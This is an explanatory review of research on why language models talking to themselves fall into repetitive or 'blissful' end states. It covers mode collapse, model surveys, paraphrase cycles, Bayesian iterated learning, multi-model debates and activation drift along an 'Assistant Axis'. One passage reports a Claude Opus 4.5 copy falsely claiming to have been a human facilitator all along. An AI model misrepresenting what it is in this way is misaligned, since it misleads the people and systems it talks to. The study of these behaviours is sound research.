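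On creative writing, the Think model's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Such a model would tend to keep returning to one idea in new words, as some self-dialogues do. Some of the narrowing is an improvement. Part of the variety lost on tasks with a right answer was mistakes, and a judge model rated the post-trained stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

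*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's tendency to write about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Different models, similar answers

Models from different companies also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real use, and generated 50 responses per request from each model. They measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Among the 25 models reported in detail, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared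 it to a river. Two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 0.8 threshold is easier to exceed than it looks. Because responses to the same request share a topic and a style, 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded it even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than first appeared. People also compare time to a river, and neither study includes human answers for comparison. Jiang and colleagues say they have not established the cause, which could lie in the original training text as well as in post-training.

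### A survey of end states

All these experiments concern single replies. In February 2026, aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan published a survey of self-dialogues, "models have some pretty funny attractor states". They ran each model against itself for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and five opening prompts, such as "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want." The survey inspired *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, which found that two Claudes either argue about which is the real one or start greeting the human operator.

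GPT-5.2 tended to design systems, numbering the versions and asking for further specifications. One conversation that opened with climbing moved on to how gyms grade their routes, and then to two short lines about grades being local, repeated verbatim. Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into incoherent text about the cosmos. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. In one conversation, its copies questioned how honest their self-descriptions were, said goodbye and exchanged blank messages until one remarked that the silence had become another loop.

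The researchers then wrote a system prompt to suppress GPT-5.2's habit. The prompt banned frameworks, protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees, and asked for natural conversation. The copies began by discussing people who are busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure, and they finished with a set of rules for drafting a paragraph. When the researchers combined the ban with the topic of climbing, all three conversations stayed on climbing but became technical analyses of how a climber's grip fails. The habit therefore persisted despite both a change of subject and a direct prohibition, as one would expect of a disposition. A weakness of the ban was that it put a long list of engineering terms into the context of every message.

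The survey also tested OLMo checkpoints, this time mainly with 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning produced the tightest loops. An early checkpoint repeated policy-like bullet points and added ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations ended up alternating between two polite offers of help, repeated word for word. After preference training, the copies wrote coding tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots advanced. Early reinforcement learning gave the richest content, including discussions of physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in what the survey calls "zen" exchanges, such as "(Just being. Together.)".

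A reader of the survey measured the repetition by compressing the published transcripts, since repetitive text shrinks more. Files from the supervised checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Think model shrank 17- to 54-fold, while files from its later stages shrank 15- to 17-fold. This supports the first part of the sequence. The zen endings would barely affect these ratios, because such short messages take up little of a file.

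Preference training thus made self-dialogues more varied, although Karouzos and colleagues found that it made single answers less varied. The two results come from models of different sizes, and they also measure different things. A model can begin the same story every time and still move its plot forward at each turn. The preference data for the Instruct version also included multi-turn conversations, which may have taught it to keep a conversation going. Mode collapse on single prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a self-dialogue will loop.

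### Returning to the base model

The survey tentatively proposes that a long self-dialogue takes a model so far from its training examples that it stops behaving like an assistant and repeats itself as the base model does. The early supervised checkpoints fit this idea, since they looped most and had changed least from the base model. Their wording fits less well, because they kept repeating offers of help, which is assistant language. The zen endings are even harder to explain this way, because they became common only late in post-training.

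The main comparison has only five conversations per model. Readers pointed out that all five opening prompts were vague invitations to explore, which may encourage spiritual or effusive talk. The climbing tests address this concern only for GPT-5.2. Another reader doubted that the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had used the stated system prompt, because the copies wrote from the start as if both were AIs.

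Maiti and colleagues found that base models also loop, so post-training cannot be necessary for looping. It is a better explanation of where a conversation ends up. The OLMo checkpoints are useful evidence for this because, within each version, only post-training changed from one checkpoint to the next, and the conversations went from polite offers of help to stories and then to zen. Comparisons of GPT-5.2 with Claude and debates between models also show model-specific endpoints, but they are less informative because the models differ in both base model and post-training. The survey does not identify which training examples or rewards caused the changes in OLMo. Training a model to refuse requests and training it to agree with its user are two obvious candidates, but Kong and colleagues found that neither tuning models to refuse less nor steering them against excessive agreement reliably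 increased variety.

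## How small leanings grow from turn to turn

Post-training can give a model a leaning too slight to notice in any single reply. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in June 2025 that a self-dialogue makes such a leaning obvious, because each message builds on the previous one and goes a little further in the same direction.

### The repeated image

Alexander's analogy comes from image generation. Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT a well-known meme photograph and asked it to show the scene five seconds later, then repeated the request hundreds of times, using each result as the next input. The early frames continued the scene plausibly, but by the end, monstrous caricatures of Black people had replaced everything else. Alexander reports that the same thing happens when the model is asked to reproduce the image. It cannot do this exactly, and if its small errors tend in one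 direction, they add up. He suspects a slight bias toward adding diversity, which may come from the training data or from developers' corrections to earlier models that drew mostly white people.

The analogy is better evidence that errors accumulate than that this particular bias is responsible, because a different bias, such as a habit of darkening each copy slightly, might produce similar pictures.

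Alexander proposes that Claude has a slight spiritual bias. He thinks a model trained to show certain traits simulates a character who would have them, and so picks up that character's other traits. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the nearest familiar character is "kind of a hippie". Claude still answers the question when a user asks about flatworm genetics. The bias builds up only "absent any grounding", when nothing from outside redirects the conversation.

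### A simple model of accumulation

Let x(t) be the strength of a theme at turn t, starting from zero:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here a is the share of the theme that carries over to the next turn, and b is the push the model adds each turn. If a is below 1, x settles at b/(1 − a). The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to transcripts. In both rows, b = 0.02.

| Situation | a | Turn 7 | Turn 30 | Final level |
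|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies respond only to each other | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Outside input arrives regularly | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The same leaning ends up 25 times stronger in the first row. This would explain why a person chatting with Claude rarely sees the bliss state. It also fits Anthropic's finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 could leave the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase.

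Alexander describes a tiny bias accumulating over hundreds of interactions, but the copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness almost at once. The open-ended prompt probably brought up that subject directly, so accumulation explains what came later better than it explains the first phase.

In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Kyle Fish said he had expected two copies to go to some extreme but was surprised that they reached the same one so consistently. He suggested that other tendencies may be present and this one is "subtly stronger than the rest". In the equation above, a push half as strong leads to a level half as high, so no single tendency comes to dominate. One would dominate if tendencies grew by multiplication. If one theme's weight grows by 10% per turn and another's by 5%, the ratio of the first to the second grows fourfold by turn 30 and about a hundredfold by turn 100.

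### Why the conversations go quiet

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected to Alexander's theory. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it winds down into silence. The equation doesn't explain the silence either, because with a and b fixed, x rises to its final level and stays there.

Fish replied that simple extrapolation fails even earlier. It would predict that discussions of consciousness lead to ever deeper philosophy, but they instead go through "phase changes", first to speculation, then to manic bliss and finally to calm. This describes the transcripts well but does not explain what causes the changes.

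Sam Bowman's account of the order of events suggests a cause. He says that, whatever the subject, the copies reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation, and only then move into bliss. In an ordinary conversation, people answer thanks with thanks and a farewell with a shorter farewell, and then they leave. Copies that cannot leave have to keep answering farewells. If each reply were 80% as long as the one before, a 300-word message would shrink to three or four words in 20 turns. Feedback can therefore produce silence if it amplifies brevity. Collier's objection defeats the version of the theory in which only excitement accumulates.

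Readers commenting on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* discuss a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in which one tried to stop and couldn't. It wrote that the conversation was finished and claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. The program delivered this as another message. The second copy took the claim seriously and reflected on having talked to a person, and the exchange continued to the 30-turn limit.

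The silence at the end might also come from the genre. Bowman mentions that accounts of jhana, a series of meditative states, move from manic joy to a calm emptiness, though he suspects the resemblance is a coincidence or reflects something more general. A model that has begun to write about meditation may follow the same order. But conversations between later Claude models also shrink to single emoji without a bliss phase, which favours the explanation based on closing rituals. Researchers could test this directly by introducing a new subject when a model first expresses thanks and checking whether the conversation still ends in silence.

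### Applying the same step repeatedly

Mathematicians would describe the loop as a repeated random map. A rule P turns the current text into the next, T(n+1) = P(T(n)), and the rule is random because the model samples its words. Repeating it can lead to a fixed point, where the text stops changing, or to a cycle, where the text repeats the same few states in order.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had language models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The English test set included 1,000 human-written sentences. The wording fell into two-step cycles, although one would expect it to wander. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection", and its other phrases alternated too.

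Wang and colleagues measured the cycles by scoring how similar each paraphrase was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A two-step cycle makes sense because the task forbids repeating the current sentence, and the sentence before it is already a likely paraphrase. When the researchers also required each version to differ from the one two rounds earlier, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

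The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the researchers alternated among four models or four prompts, and raising the temperature didn't break them until the text became nonsense. A prompt asking for more varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. However, the standard procedure was to generate ten candidates and keep the most probable, which favours convergence. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles.

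These results do not transfer directly to all self-dialogues, because a reply is usually not a paraphrase. They apply best to the late stages, when two copies thank each other in slightly different words. The OLMo checkpoint that alternated between two offers of help had reached the same kind of cycle. Unlike a paraphrase chain, whose state is one sentence that can recur, a self-dialogue has the whole transcript as its state. Because the transcript grows every turn, it never returns to an earlier state, and only the latest messages can settle into a pattern.

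### When a chain reveals the model

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed a chain of learners, in which each learns from the one before it, and described when such a process stops depending on its starting point.

1. A learner sees data d from the previous learner.
2. It computes the probability of each hypothesis h about what produced the data, using Bayes' rule: P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h)·P(h). The prior P(h) is its bias before seeing the data, and the result is the posterior.
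3. It draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior.
4. It generates new data from that hypothesis for the next learner.

They proved that the probability of a learner holding hypothesis h converges to the prior P(h), whatever the first learner saw. The starting data directly influence only the first learner, while every learner applies the prior.

Suppose the learners consider two writing styles, plain with a prior of 80% and mystical with a prior of 20%, and a message looks like its true style 90% of the time. If the first writer is mystical, the next has a 63% chance of being mystical. That chance falls to 23% by the fifth learner and 20% by the tenth. It also approaches 20% if the first writer is plain.

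If self-dialogues worked this way, the opening would stop mattering, and the share of conversations in each end state would measure the model's own bias. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of prompts for this purpose, but it also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

Under the theorem, however, a 20% leaning ends up at 20% rather than growing. A leaning can grow if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis. If messages in the example looked like their true style only 70% of the time, the plain style would remain more likely even after a mystical-looking message, so every learner would choose it and the 80% leaning would become 100%. With the original 90%, learners following the same rule would copy whichever style they saw, and the long-run split would be even. Griffiths and Kalish likewise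 find that the outcome for such learners depends on both the prior and the information passed along. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether language models sample or decide deterministically. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training amplifies a model's prior biases if its in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

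An ordinary self-dialogue breaks most of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition | Self-dialogue with full history |
|---|---|
| Each learner sees only the previous learner's data | Each copy sees the opening and every message since |
| All learners share one prior | The weights match, but the instructions may differ |
| Learners sample from the posterior | Low temperature and nucleus sampling favour likely text |
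| The chain can get from any state to any other | Verbatim loops can trap it |

The first condition matters most, because an opening that stays in the context can influence every later turn. The base models that Maiti and colleagues tested came closer to meeting it, since each saw only the other's last message, but the two models differed and so had different priors. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a loop that the chain cannot leave. When a chain has several sinks, the starting point affects which one it ends up in. Strict alternation between two states, as in the paraphrase cycles, also prevents convergence.

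Even a chain that met every condition would show what a model readily writes, which may differ from what it prefers in any deeper sense. In the discussion of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one participant compares an attractor state to a person who eats every potato chip in the bowl even though they are full.

### Debates among seven models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is the broadest test of whether end states are specific to particular models. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. Seven models debated copies of themselves and, in 17 pairings, one another. One side received arguments for a proposition and the other arguments against it. Claude Opus 4.5 also debated itself, but for only ten turns.

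Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, leaving mostly differences in manner. In debates between copies, each model's final replies tended to occupy their own region of the embedding space. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". When the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the replies again ended in similar regions.

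Ko and Geiping's main separation score makes the regions look more distinct than they are. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat values above 1 as evidence of separation. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes the spread of both, so the score exceeds 1 almost by definition, and two completely overlapping groups of equal spread would score 2. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for tight, separate groups, is more informative. It was 0.07 when they grouped the replies by model and −0.03 by topic, so the model matters more than the topic, but the groups overlap heavily.

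The debates did not all converge either. In five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the last turn than at the first. The first-turn distance is identical for six models, presumably because that turn is the opening text Ko and Geiping supplied. Plots of the models spreading out from a common start may therefore partly show each model switching from the supplied text to its own style.

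When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner's usual endpoint, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and its partners moved further toward its endpoint than it moved toward theirs, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it had only one partner.

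Some of this movement may be due to chance. If a model's self-debate ends unusually far from its partner, a new run will tend to end closer even without any influence. This would inflate the measured movement most for models with widely scattered endpoints. Haiku's endpoints were about twice as scattered as those of Qwen 3.5 or GPT-4o mini, yet it moved less than either, so its resistance is probably real.

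Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether the two models had really tested their consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised the question as a "critical metacognitive insight" and continued the theme.

### Disposition or style

These results could reflect only style. Embeddings pick up stock phrases and formatting, and even the neutral discussants received the same instruction to contribute to a "vibrant online discussion forum". Kong and colleagues could also tell models apart throughout their conversations, but this is possible without an attractor. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models give similar answers to single requests, though small differences in manner could persist despite that similarity.

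Haiku offers better evidence for a disposition because it showed the same habit in two quite different experiments. The conversation itself was also its most common topic in Anthropic's open-ended self-dialogues, which had no debate roles or assigned subjects. It is hard to attribute the habit to one protocol when it appears in both settings and partners pick it up.

The debates also help answer Collier's objection. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support for the propositions and did not grow steadily more extreme. A judge model's agreement score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. For GPT-4o mini, the share of purely social or transitional content rose from about 2% to half. Claude Opus 4.5 ended one debate with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." None of the 20 topics was spiritual, so agreement alone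 can evidently lead a conversation to stillness.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when its character shifts. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The roles differed mainly along one dimension, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was near the consultants and reviewers. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average across the other roles.

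They then followed this measure through conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. Each model stayed close to its assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, especially when the user pressed it to reflect on its own processes. Copies of Claude take up these same subjects when they have complete freedom.

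The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well, accounting for 53 to 77% of the variation, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. A model therefore doesn't need to build up drift internally, since the text of the conversation can preserve it. In a self-dialogue, the "user" is another copy that may have drifted too, so each strange message makes a strange reply more likely. A person who asks for a checklist would bring the model back. This makes the carry-over a in the equation more concrete, although Lu and colleagues did not test self-dialogues. Li and colleagues, cited by Ko and Geiping, found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

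Drift might also explain the mysticism. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Pushing base models toward the assistant end made them mention spiritual or religious purposes less often. These results fit the suggestion in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* that a long self-dialogue returns a model to base-model behaviour. But the push was extreme, none of the models was Claude, and Qwen more often invented a human life story. The theory also doesn't fit GPT-5.2, whose self-dialogues turned into numbered specifications, which look more like exaggerated assistant behaviour than a drift away from it.

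Lu and colleagues could test this idea with their method of stopping activations from falling below a normal level on the axis. In their experiments, it cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities. If drift causes the mystical endings, they should disappear from self-dialogues run with this limit. Any conversations that still shrink to farewells and silence must do so for another reason.
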